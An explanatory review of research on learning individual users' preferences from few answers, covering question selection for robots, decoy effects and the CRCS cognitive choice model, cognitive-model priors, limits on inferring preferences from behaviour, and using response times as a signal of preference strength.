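Answering questions can be a poor experience even when the options are distinct and informative. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) had 14 people teach robots how to hand over objects and express emotions through gestures. Participants ranked three movements at a time, and the study compared three methods of choosing them. The first chose movements by information gain. The second, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, drew new movements from around the current best guess and shifted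 towards the ones people ranked highly. The third, the researchers' own CMA-ES-IG, drew many movements the same way, grouped them into clusters and showed the centre of each, so the options improved over time but remained distinct.

In simulations comparing information gain, CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG, information gain learned preferences most accurately when there were four features. With 32 features, it was the least accurate and took more than six seconds to choose each question. People in the study also liked it least, giving it an average score of 0.63 on a scale from 0 (least preferred method) to 2 (most preferred), compared with 0.89 for CMA-ES and 1.48 for CMA-ES-IG.

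The reason is that information gain picks movements that score equally on the current estimate of the user's preferences, since ranking those is most informative. As the estimate improves, these movements differ only in ways unrelated to what the user is known to want, and none of them is especially good. The user keeps seeing mediocre movements and concludes that the system isn't learning, even though it is. Participants rated the ordinary evolutionary search as harder to use than CMA-ES-IG, probably because its movements looked alike. Their ease ratings for CMA-ES-IG and information gain did not differ significantly, so information gain's low ranking probably reflects the lack of visible progress. The study had 14 participants, all university students, so this is only suggestive, but an assistant that relies on people's willingness to keep answering may do better to include its current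 best guess among the options, even when another option would be more informative.

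## How can a model of human decision-making reduce the number of answers?

A system that chooses questions by information gain needs a choice model, usually the Bradley-Terry model. It uses the model to predict how people with different preferences would reply, and then to work out which preferences make the actual reply likely. If people don't choose in the way the model assumes, the system picks worse questions and misinterprets the answers, and asking more questions may only make it more confident in a wrong conclusion.

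*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two sightseeing trips, one to Paris and one to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London. A travel agent then adds a third option, the same London trip without the coffee. Although this option is plainly worse than the other London trip and so shouldn't affect anyone's decision, the share choosing London with coffee might rise to 40%. The third option is called a decoy, and the shift it causes is a context effect, a change in people's choice between two options that depends on what else is on offer. Psychologists have found context effects within individuals as well as in group averages, and biologists have found them in jays and honeybees.

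The Bradley-Terry model can't produce this shift. With three options, it gives option A the probability

P(A) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(C)))

The ratio of P(A) to P(B) depends only on u(A) and u(B), so a new option must take people from Paris and London in proportion to their existing shares. London with coffee could keep its 30% or lose some of it, but it could not gain any.

### What a Bradley-Terry learner concludes

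Suppose that, with all three trips on offer, 58% of people choose Paris, 40% London with coffee and 2% London without it. The original two-way choice implies that Paris is ahead of London by ln(70/30) = 0.85 units of utility. A learner given only the three-way choice estimates this difference as ln(58/40) = 0.37, less than half as much. It estimates the value of coffee as ln(40/2) = 3.0, eight times its estimate of the difference between the cities. It would therefore predict that 93% of people would choose London with coffee over Paris without it. People avoid London without coffee because it is easy to see that London with coffee is better, but the learner's model can attribute near-unanimous choices only to a large difference in utility.

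The same problem arises with a single user. Suppose an assistant initially considers a user equally likely to prefer Paris or London, and a plain comparison would reveal the true preference 80% of the time. With the decoy present, a user who prefers London picks it 90% of the time, while a user who prefers Paris picks Paris only 65% of the time and London the other 35%. If the user picks Paris, the probability that they prefer it is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.10) = 87%. If they pick London, the probability that they prefer it is only 72%. A learner that ignores the decoy would use 80% in both cases. After the user picks London twice, it would put the probability that they prefer London at 94% instead of 87%, and it may stop asking too soon.

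A choice model that includes context effects would give each answer the right weight. A system could learn these effects from the user's answers, but that takes answers it could otherwise use to learn what the user wants. If psychologists already know how context affects choices, the system can start with that knowledge.

### Choosing well with imperfect information

Computational rationality explains context effects as the result of people choosing as well as their cognitive limits allow, whereas some researchers take these effects as evidence that people have no stable preferences. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) describes behaviour as optimal for the person's preferences, subject to those limits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends a closely related idea, resource rationality, as a starting assumption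 for models of human decisions, because the usual models leave out limits on thinking.

A small calculation shows how a decoy could sway a person with fixed preferences. Suppose the utilities of trips average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a person's estimate of any trip's utility has an error with the same standard deviation. Their best guess is then halfway between their estimate and the average. If they estimate Paris at 1.0 and London at 0.8, their best guesses are 0.5 and 0.4, so they choose Paris.

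Now add the decoy, which they also estimate at 0.8. They can see without any estimating that it is the worse of the two London trips. An estimate of 0.8 could be too high or too low, and beating another option makes it more likely that the estimate for the better trip was too low. The best guess for London with coffee rises to 0.80 and the best guess for the decoy falls to 0. The person now chooses London. (This exaggerates the effect, because it treats the two London trips as unrelated when they differ only by a coffee.)

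Someone who uses comparisons in this way will make better choices on average than someone who relies on noisy estimates alone, although the method also makes them susceptible to decoys.

### How CRCS works

De Peuter and colleagues turned this idea into a choice model that a preference-learning system can use. They started from a psychological model that Andrew Howes and colleagues published in 2016, in which a person never perceives the options perfectly but receives two kinds of noisy information:

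1. An estimate of each option's utility, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true value. The spread of the curve is called the calculation noise.
2. A comparison of every pair of options on every attribute, which comes out as higher, lower or about equal. Each attribute has a tolerance, so a person might treat two hotel prices as equal if they differ by less than $10. With a small probability, ε, the result of a comparison is random.

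The person combines all this using Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The learner has to infer how much weight the person gives each attribute, along with their calculation noise, ε and tolerances.

The learner sees only the options and the choice, so it has to consider every impression the person might have had. The probability of a choice is the total probability of the impressions that would lead to it. Three options with two attributes give six comparisons, which can come out in 3⁶ = 729 ways. Six options with 21 attributes give 315 comparisons, which can come out in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways. The impressions also differ in their utility estimates, which vary continuously. For each impression, the learner must also calculate the utilities the person would expect by averaging over all the sets of options that could have given the same impression.

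Random sampling can approximate both averages, but slowly. If each took 1,000 samples, testing one hypothesis about a user against one choice would take a million samples. In one experiment, De Peuter and colleagues tracked up to five million hypotheses per user.

They therefore trained two neural networks to approximate the results. The first takes a person's impressions and parameters and predicts the utilities that the person would expect. Its training examples are simulated, so the true utilities are known, and training minimizes the squared error. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the expected value, which is the quantity the model uses. The second network, called the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS), takes the options and a hypothesis about the user and predicts the probability of each choice. It is trained on simulated people whose choices follow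 the first network's predictions. The slow computation happens before anyone uses the system, and afterwards each probability takes one pass through a network.

On gambles with three options, the first network ranked the utilities in the same order as the slow sampling method 92.3% of the time. CRCS also reproduced the range of decoy effects in the original model, but responded less than that model did to changes in calculation noise.

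CRCS leaves out one kind of context effect. When every hotel on a page is expensive, a user might pay more attention to reviews, so that the level of one attribute changes the weight of another. An existing model called the Linear Context Logit (LCL) learns such effects. It is a Bradley-Terry model whose weights shift according to

w′ = w + A x̄

where w holds the user's usual weights, x̄ the average attributes of the options on display, and A a table of numbers that the system learns from choices. For d attributes, A has d² entries, or 441 for 21 attributes. CRCS needs only d + 2 extra numbers, 23 in the same case, and psychology supplies a rough idea of most of them. De Peuter and colleagues combined the two models by feeding the shifted weights into CRCS and called the result LC-CRCS.

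### Tests on recorded human choices

The researchers compared the models on four datasets of real choices. They fitted each model to part of the data, then measured the probability it gave to the options people picked in the rest. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) for each model.

| Dataset | Options per question | Guessing | Bradley-Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
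| Hotels | 3 | 33.3% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Voting districts (District-Smart) | 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Alternative-fuel cars (Car-Alt) | 6 | 16.7% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Rental properties | 3 | 33.3% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 54.6% |

LC-CRCS was significantly better than Bradley-Terry and LCL on three of the datasets, but the gains over Bradley-Terry were only 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. On Car-Alt, LCL did best, although its lead over CRCS was not significant. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that a shortage of training data explains the Car-Alt result. For hotels, they could generate new questions by drawing three hotels at random from a list of 200. In Car-Alt, each car's description depended on the participant (the price was relative to their income, for instance), so the researchers had to train the networks on the limited sets of cars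 in the data.

A question with only two options cannot contain a decoy, so asking only about pairs would avoid the problem. But pairs provide less information than larger questions, and the attribute comparisons in CRCS affect choices between pairs too. These comparisons may explain the small improvement on voting districts, where every question was a pair.

The most relevant test gave the models few answers. It used the rental-property data, in which each participant had ranked between 530 and 1,060 groups of three properties. For each of 75 participants, the researchers used these recorded rankings to simulate a 25-question interview. At each step, the system picked the recorded question with the highest expected information gain, received the participant's actual first choice, and updated its model of that person. The researchers then measured how well the system predicted the participant's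 remaining choices.

CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted significantly better than the other models after every question. LCL had nearly matched CRCS when it could learn from most of a participant's answers, but with fewer answers it was much further behind. LC-CRCS was also significantly better than CRCS, so adding some flexibility helped even with little data. These results are good evidence that building psychology into a model is most useful when answers are scarce. But the paper compares accuracy after a given number of questions and doesn't work out how many questions CRCS saves. The rental data also favour CRCS. Each property had only two attributes, and the psychologists who collected the data designed the questions to cover the full range of decoy effects, whereas an ordinary set of options may contain few decoys or none.

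### Does it recover what people want?

A model could predict choices well and still be wrong about the preferences behind them. De Peuter and colleagues checked for this with the voting districts. The original participants had judged which of two districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked the districts within six larger sets. A model that correctly inferred people's idea of compactness from the pairs should rank the districts in each larger set much as the groups did.

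Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Against the human rankings, CRCS scored 0.62, LC-CRCS 0.53, LCL 0.29 and Bradley-Terry 0.16. CRCS therefore ordered about 81% of pairs the same way as the human rankings, compared with 58% for Bradley-Terry.

That is a large difference, but it depended on a carefully chosen prior. Without it, CRCS scored −0.17, worse than Bradley-Terry. The researchers think this happened because they pooled data from many people with slightly different ideas of compactness, and CRCS wrongly attributed the disagreement to context effects. Their prior attributed nearly all the inconsistency to calculation noise and almost none to faulty comparisons. They tuned it on one of the six rankings, then included that ranking in the final score. The prior also assumed much more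 calculation noise than the range they list for training the networks. I would therefore treat 0.62 as a sign of what CRCS can do with the right assumptions, not as the accuracy to expect for a new user. The result also concerns a group's shared idea of compactness, so it is only weak evidence of how well the model separates one person's taste from another's.

### Simulated designers

De Peuter and colleagues also tried CRCS on practical design problems. In one, a designer chooses the thickness of five metal parts in the front of a car, trading off three objectives. In another, the designer weighs six objectives for a water drainage network. The system showed three designs at a time and recommended the design that looked best given the answers so far. Across 300 simulated runs of each task, the recommendations were close to the designer's ideal after about ten questions.

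The simulated designers made their choices using CRCS itself, so the learner's choice model was exactly right, which it never would be with a real designer. The tests show that the method can recover preferences when its assumptions hold, but they included no Bradley-Terry learner, so they don't show that ten questions is fewer than such a learner would need. In a third task, planning how to synthesize molecules, the personalized plans scored higher than a standard planner's. But the standard planner had no information about the simulated chemist's preferences, so any reasonable choice model would probably have produced some improvement.

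Applying CRCS to an AI assistant would take further work. The networks handle only a fixed number of options, and each option needs a list of attributes. A system could compute these attributes for a piece of text, but the model would still leave out how people read and interpret the text. De Peuter and colleagues suggest adding these processes to the model.

### Training on simulated choices first

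Cognitive models can also supply training data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to predict how many people would choose each of two gambles. Neural networks usually need more human data than psychologists can afford to collect, so the researchers generated training data with an existing psychological model called BEAST. BEAST combines an estimate of each gamble's average payoff with tendencies such as expecting the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret. The network first learned to reproduce BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 made-up problems, and the researchers then adjusted it slightly using real choices.

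On a competition dataset with only 90 problems, a network trained on the human data alone typically mispredicted the share of people choosing a gamble by 27 percentage points. BEAST was off by 10 points, and a network trained first on BEAST's predictions and then on the human data was off by 7. This network did better than BEAST because training on the human data corrected some of the theory's mistakes.

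Bourgin and colleagues then collected a much larger dataset, with more than 240,000 choices on 13,006 problems, to see how long the head start lasted. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the typical error was 13 points with the simulated choices and 20 points without. With all the data, it was just under 10 points either way. Like population priors, a cognitive model helps most at the start, but it comes from theory and needs no answers from earlier users. These networks predict what a group will do on average, so an assistant would still have to learn how its own user differs from the group.

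Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed the same approach for systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system would normally annoy its first users with many poor decisions, so they pre-trained it on simulated users to give it a "warm start". In one project, a phone app had to decide when to send a limited number of notifications encouraging people to run. The researchers had records of when people ran, but not of when people decided against running or how notifications affected them. They filled these gaps with theories of memory and decision-making. The system used its notifications more effectively than one that ignored the user's circumstances, but tests with real users were still under way.

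Zhang and colleagues also warn that cognitive models describe an average person by default, and that a system trained on simulated people can only be as good as the simulation.

### Making cognitive models fast enough to use

Many cognitive models simulate behaviour but give no formula for its probability, so fitting one to a user can take a very long time. *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski, 2022) gives the example of a model of how people's eyes move as they search a computer menu. Earlier researchers allowed 700 hours of processor time to fit it to a single case, and their methods probably still did not find the best fit.

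Hämäläinen and colleagues trained a network on about 1,000 simulated users. Like VPL, it summarizes each user in a code and uses that code to predict what the user will do next. Unlike CRCS, it doesn't estimate the parameters of the original theory, which makes it easier to train but harder to interpret.

Given one complete search by a simulated user, it predicted that user's next actions with 95.3% accuracy. Networks trained in two other ways on the same simulated data needed nine searches to reach about the same accuracy. A program given the user's true parameters scored 97.0%, the best possible result. Predicting the population's average behaviour gave 92.1%, so learning about the individual added only about three percentage points.

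The researchers then built an assistant and tested it with only simulated users. It watched a user search one submenu and suggested where to look next. This cut the average search time by 45.7%, from 4.77 to 2.59 seconds. An assistant that was given the target from the start cut it by 46.0%. The network took about 8 milliseconds to respond to each action, while the two slower alternatives took more than a second and cut search time by less than 17%.

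Hämäläinen and colleagues also tested what happens when the cognitive model is wrong, by training on simulated users whose eyes moved to a random place about 35% of the time. Adding these faulty simulations to data from correctly simulated users improved predictions when there were fewer than about 200 correct users, and made them worse when there were more. An inaccurate cognitive model can therefore help when data are scarce, but a system should rely on it less as real data accumulate. The errors in this test were random, and they note that systematic errors need separate study.

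### Learning each person's rules

People also simplify options before comparing them, and different people simplify differently. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns each person's simplifications. The method first learns a rule for each attribute, such as ignoring the attribute or counting it only above a threshold, and then combines the results with a fixed formula such as Bradley-Terry. The rule for one attribute can also depend on the value of another.

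They tested it on people's judgments about which of two patients should receive a kidney. For one participant, having a dependent counted strongly in a patient's favour, but having a second made little difference. The extra years a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. An ordinary weighted sum can't represent either rule.

The method predicted 90% of choices in both studies, which had 15 and 40 participants, while logistic regression with a simple weighted sum predicted 90% and 89%. The advantage was larger for artificial decision-makers that the researchers had programmed with such rules (89% against 85%). For real people, the benefit so far is that the method explains their decisions better. Cousins and colleagues trained on 70% of each person's answers and did not test whether the method needs fewer. Their method also doesn't address decoys. One extension they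 describe, for larger sets of options, assumes that adding an option leaves the ratio between the others' probabilities of being chosen unchanged, an assumption that the London trip without coffee violates.

All of these models assume that people take each question at face value. Keurulainen and colleagues point out that a person may also think about what the system believes. If a car website keeps asking a user to compare cheap used cars, the user may realize that the site has put them in the wrong group and exaggerate their answers to correct it. A simulated user could infer the system's beliefs from its questions fairly well. A system that took the exaggerated answers literally would overcorrect.

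### Can behaviour reveal preferences at all?

A more basic objection is that no amount of behaviour can separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a user always chooses Paris. They may want Paris and choose well, hate Paris and reliably choose whatever they like least, or want nothing in particular and pick Paris regardless. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing more of the user's choices can't show which is correct.

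Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't help. A description of someone who wants Paris and chooses sensibly is only two minus signs shorter than a description of someone who wants the opposite and always does the opposite of what they want. A person with no wants is simpler still, since only their behaviour has to be described. A realistic account, with human desires and biases, is more complex because it contains more information than the behaviour itself. They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply.

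CRCS accepts this conclusion and assumes that people try to choose what they want but that particular kinds of noise get in their way. This rules out the hypothesis that someone hates Paris but always chooses it. Under these assumptions, preferences and limitations affect choices differently. A stronger preference for Paris raises its share of choices in every question, while context effects depend on which other options are present, so asking varied questions can distinguish the two.

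Armstrong and Mindermann accept that computational rationality could in theory provide a prior over planners, but consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection seems weaker against CRCS, which infers the user's goals and takes only the limitations from psychology. The practical difficulty is harder to dismiss, because on the voting districts CRCS went from −0.17 to 0.62 when the researchers changed their assumptions about where inconsistent answers come from, and the choices had not shown which assumptions were right.

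### How accurate does the choice model have to be?

Even a good cognitive model will be partly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They studied people performing tasks rather than answering questions, but the problem is the same.

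Their first result is that, when actions can vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the one the system infers. The proof works by changing the person's behaviour only at the precise actions the system observed. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

Their second result gives a guarantee:

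expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Halving this error halves the limit on the squared error. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, a person who prefers an option must never switch away from it because its reward rises. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't choose vanilla because the chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found that the condition can fail even in simple navigation problems.

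In their experiments, the reward error fell steadily as the human model improved. One experiment used recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and a system that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. But the researchers combined all ten players into a single model, so they tested it on an average player rather than on individuals.

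Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because it measured error differently. Suppose the true rewards for two options are 0.01 and 0, and a system infers 0 and 0.01. The numerical error is tiny, but the system picks the wrong option. If it infers 100 and 0, the numerical error is large, but the system picks the right one. Skalse and Abate therefore used a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same order. By this measure, very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also criticized Hong and colleagues for leaving open whether log-concavity usually holds.

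The trip example contains both kinds of error. The Bradley-Terry learner underestimated the lead of Paris over London but still ranked the cities correctly. Its overestimate of the value of coffee was more serious, because it would have sent people to London when they prefer Paris. The guarantee from Hong and colleagues probably doesn't extend to CRCS. It requires both the real person's behavior and the assumed model to be log-concave. De Peuter and colleagues report that fitting CRCS can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best, which couldn't happen if that condition held. They restarted the fitting up to 50 times to reduce the risk.

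An imperfect cognitive model may still be worth using, since the alternative is usually a cruder one. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), systems that assumed the standard noisy model made very poor inferences about people with systematic biases such as short-sightedness. Systems that assumed the right type of bias did much better in many cases, even when they were wrong about its strength. If this holds for real people, knowing which biases people have matters more to a designer than knowing exactly how strong those biases are.

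### Learning the biases from data

A designer could also let a neural network learn people's biases, since there are so many possible biases that any handwritten list is likely to be incomplete. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that assumes the student has trouble resisting short-term pleasures might conclude that they enjoy writing through the night, when they had actually underestimated how long the work would take.

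Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues still had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also either gave the system some tasks where it already knew what the person wanted, or assumed that the person was close to optimal. In both cases, a neural network learned how simulated people planned, and the system used the network to infer what they wanted.

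Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between known biases and learned ones. Their 2019 result depended on the neural planners of the time, but a shortage of data from each user would limit a better network too.

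LC-CRCS is one such middle ground. In the 25-question interviews, it predicted better than CRCS, which has only the built-in effects, and LCL, which has to learn all the effects.

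## What does the time taken to answer reveal?

Choice models such as CRCS use what a person picks but not how long they take. A user who immediately chooses one of two hotels probably cares more about the difference than a user who hesitates before making the same choice. Software can record the time without asking the user for anything more, and researchers have had such records for decades. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) cites Mosteller and Nogee's experiment with small bets as an early example.

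### How evidence builds up to a choice

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average speed equal to the utility difference, u. The person chooses option A when the total reaches a barrier at +a, and option B when it reaches −a. If u is large, the total usually goes almost straight to the better option's barrier, but if u is small, it wanders for longer and sometimes ends at the wrong one. A more cautious person has a higher barrier, so they take longer but choose more consistently.

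A simplified version from 2007, the EZ-diffusion model, keeps the drift fixed for each question and starts the evidence exactly midway between the barriers. It gives two short formulas:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

mean decision time = (a/u) tanh(au)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When the options are equally good, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with every utility multiplied by 2a, so a system that discards the times is left with the standard model.

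Suppose a user has a barrier of 1 and prefers one hotel to another by 2 units of utility. They choose the better hotel with probability 0.982, after 0.48 seconds on average. If they prefer it by 3 units, the probability is 0.998 and the mean time is 0.33 seconds. Ten choices in a row for the better hotel are likely in both cases (83% and 98%), so seeing them hardly helps to distinguish a preference of 2 units from one of 3. The mean response time, however, is almost a third shorter for the stronger preference.

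A single response time is weak evidence, because individual times vary widely around the mean. If the assistant starts at even odds between a difference of 2 and a difference of 3, seeing the user pick the better hotel raises the probability of 3 to just 50.4%. Also knowing that the choice took 0.2 seconds raises it to 62%, while knowing that it took 0.8 seconds lowers it to 27%. Distinguishing the two cases with a 5% chance of error takes about 30 timed answers, compared with several hundred untimed ones.

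### Dividing the choice by the time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turned the model into a fast way of estimating utilities. They code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, so that the average choice is tanh(au). Dividing it by the average time removes the tanh:

average choice / average time = tanh(au) / ((a/u) tanh(au)) = u/a

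For the two hotels this gives 0.964 / 0.482 = 2 and 0.995 / 0.332 = 3. If utility is a weighted sum of features, an ordinary linear regression of these ratios on the differences in features recovers the user's weights, all divided by a. Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change which option has the highest utility, so the system doesn't need the value of the barrier a.

Response times help most on easy questions. The table shows how precisely one answer measures the utility difference for a user with a barrier of 1. Precision is one divided by the variance of the estimate in large samples.

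| Utility difference | Picks the better option | Mean decision time | Precision from choice alone | Precision from choice and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 s | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The time adds no information when a question is evenly balanced. At a difference of 3, one timed answer gives about as much information as 34 untimed ones, because almost every choice is the same and only the times vary. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose users skip most of the products it recommends. A quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one, which the skip alone would not show.

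A system that doesn't use response times could ask about closer options instead, but those questions take longer to answer, and the system can't identify in advance which options the user finds close. If it uses response times, the precision per second of decision time is the same for every row of the table, so it has less need to look for difficult questions.

Response time matters only if the assistant needs to know how strong a preference is. A single untimed answer to an easy question shows which hotel the user prefers. Knowing the strength of that preference helps predict other choices, such as whether the user would pay more for a quieter room.

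Li and colleagues tested the method with simulations based on three datasets of food choices, from 42, 31 and 39 participants. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and used the fitted models to generate new answers and response times. A system then had a limited total time to find each simulated person's favourite option, discarding unpromising options as it went. In all three datasets, it made fewer mistakes when it used response times than when it didn't. However, the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the results show how much response times help when the model is right.

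### Asking each question only once

The ratio requires averages, so the method needs several answers to the same question, which few users would tolerate. Dividing a single choice by a single response time doesn't work instead, because very quick answers inflate the result. When the true difference is 2, these ratios average about 2.9.

Echenique and colleagues avoid the repetition by giving each answer the loss

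(t/2) x² − z x

where z is the choice, t the time and x the ratio that the model predicts for that question. The average loss is lowest when x equals the average choice divided by the average time. Since x comes from a model that covers all the questions, the system can learn from questions the user has answered only once.

They applied this to recorded decisions between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. For each participant, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40. On average, 6% of the predictions were wrong, fewer than with a model that used only choices. This is good evidence that real response times help a system learn about one person, but 100 answers is far more than most users of an assistant would give.

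Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, wanted a method that would also work with large neural reward models. Their method first makes a rough estimate r₀ of each utility difference, for example from the choices alone, and predicts the mean time m for each question. It then finds the final estimate r by minimizing the average of

(z − t r₀ − m (r − r₀))²

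The predicted time m multiplies only the gap between the final and rough estimates, so an error in m has little effect if the rough estimate is nearly right. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, when utilities are weighted sums of features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the utilities if only choices are used, but only polynomially if times are used too. The table shows the same pattern on a small scale.

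The method beat training on choices alone, both on artificial data and on a set of AI-generated images. But a scoring model and the EZ-diffusion formulas generated the choices and response times for the images, so the test included no human response times. The method also assumes that everyone shares one reward function.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* comes closer to the few-answer setting. Its model, based on the small language model GPT-2, reads a few choices and times and predicts the next choice. On recorded choices between food gambles, it had the following accuracy for participants it had not trained on:

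| Example answers | Choices only | Choices and times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Eight timed answers were more useful than 16 untimed ones. However, the test grouped several participants together as one new "type" of person, so it didn't measure learning about an individual. The model also received each participant's ratings of the foods, which a real new user would first have to provide. In tests on artificial data, using response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of user from 69.4% to 87.5% but lowered it for familiar ones from 92.5% to 90.5%.

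The paper argues that a model can't adapt correctly to unseen users from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Its proof covers only a simplified, single-layer model. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a user's weights from enough varied choices, so the practical reason to use response times is to reduce the number of answers needed.

### Using only the order of the times

The formulas above depend on an exact relationship between time and utility, which real people may not follow. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that faster answers tend to express stronger preferences, and only within a group of comparable answers, such as those from one annotator. Suppose a person answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. Training then favours a reward model that gives the first comparison the largest utility difference and the third the smallest,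 with each difference favouring the option the person chose. If an answer has no comparable answers, it gets the usual Bradley-Terry training.

In experiments with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry training to match its performance. Some simulated annotators were faster than others, and this difference badly affected a method that tried to convert times directly into utilities.

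Kaufmann and colleagues then tested real answer times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models. The times were not a useful signal of preference strength, even though the researchers compared each crowdworker's answers only with one another and grouped them by text length. The crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several separate qualities and give reasons, and the researchers suggest that these extra tasks may have hidden the relationship.

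Agreement between annotators was a much better signal. MultiPref has four judgments of each pair, and ranking the pairs by how far the annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points. Training with this ranking also matched ordinary training while using about 30% fewer pairs. An assistant could use agreement to learn what people in general like, but not how strongly one particular user feels.

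### Reading time and interruptions

Long responses are probably the biggest obstacle to using answer times in AI assistants. The mean times for the two hotels differed by only 0.15 seconds, less than the time it takes to read a word. More cautious decisions would produce larger differences, but when someone reads two long responses, small variations in reading speed could easily hide the decision time.

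The usual remedy is to subtract a fixed "non-decision time" for taking in the question. In the datasets Li and colleagues used, each person's non-decision time was between 0.1 and 1.9 seconds, and leaving it in made little difference to their results. This finding may not carry over from pictures of snacks to essays, because non-decision time in language tasks may depend on the text, as Sawarni and colleagues note. People may also decide before they finish reading, so the time would depend partly on where the first good or bad passage appears. Response times should therefore be more useful for images, short excerpts or one-line suggestions than for essays.

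Interruptions can distort the estimate even more. Suppose a user answers five questions about the hotels that differ by 3, and a phone call adds 30 seconds to one answer. The average time rises from 0.33 to 6.33 seconds, and the estimated difference falls from 3 to 0.16. Discarding extreme times helps. Ranking the times instead of using their exact values also helps, because one long pause then misplaces only one comparison. Li and colleagues suggest eye-tracking to detect when people stop paying attention, though few users would accept that from an assistant. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) also combines response time and attention in a model of a single decision maker.

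### Fast people and cautious people

People differ greatly in how cautious they are. Li and colleagues estimated barriers from about 0.7 to 2.5 among participants in the food-gamble dataset, which means average decision times from half a second to six seconds when two options are equally good. A two-second answer is slow for one person and quick for another, so a system with only five answers has to learn the user's normal pace as well as their taste. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* models response times with a flexible probability distribution, such as a Gamma distribution, linked to the difference in value, which allows for some of the variation.

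Differences in how quickly people answer matter more when a system pools their choices. Suppose half of users prefer a formal response by 3 units and the other half prefer a casual one by 1. On average, users prefer formal by 1 unit, but with a barrier of 1, only 56% of choices favour formal, and a pooled Bradley-Terry model infers a difference of about 0.12 units. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved that response times can correct this error even if people are anonymous and each answers only once. In recorded choices from 98 people about payments now or later, their estimate pointed about 4 degrees away from the average of the participants' individual preferences, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for estimates based on choices alone.

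That correction could help build a better population prior, but it assumes that everyone has the same barrier. If they don't, the method treats caution as indifference, and slower people count for less in the average. Li and colleagues also warn of the risks of bias against people who respond slowly, loss of privacy, and manipulation. They say businesses should get users' consent before recording response times. An assistant that measures hesitation may learn things the user did not intend to reveal.

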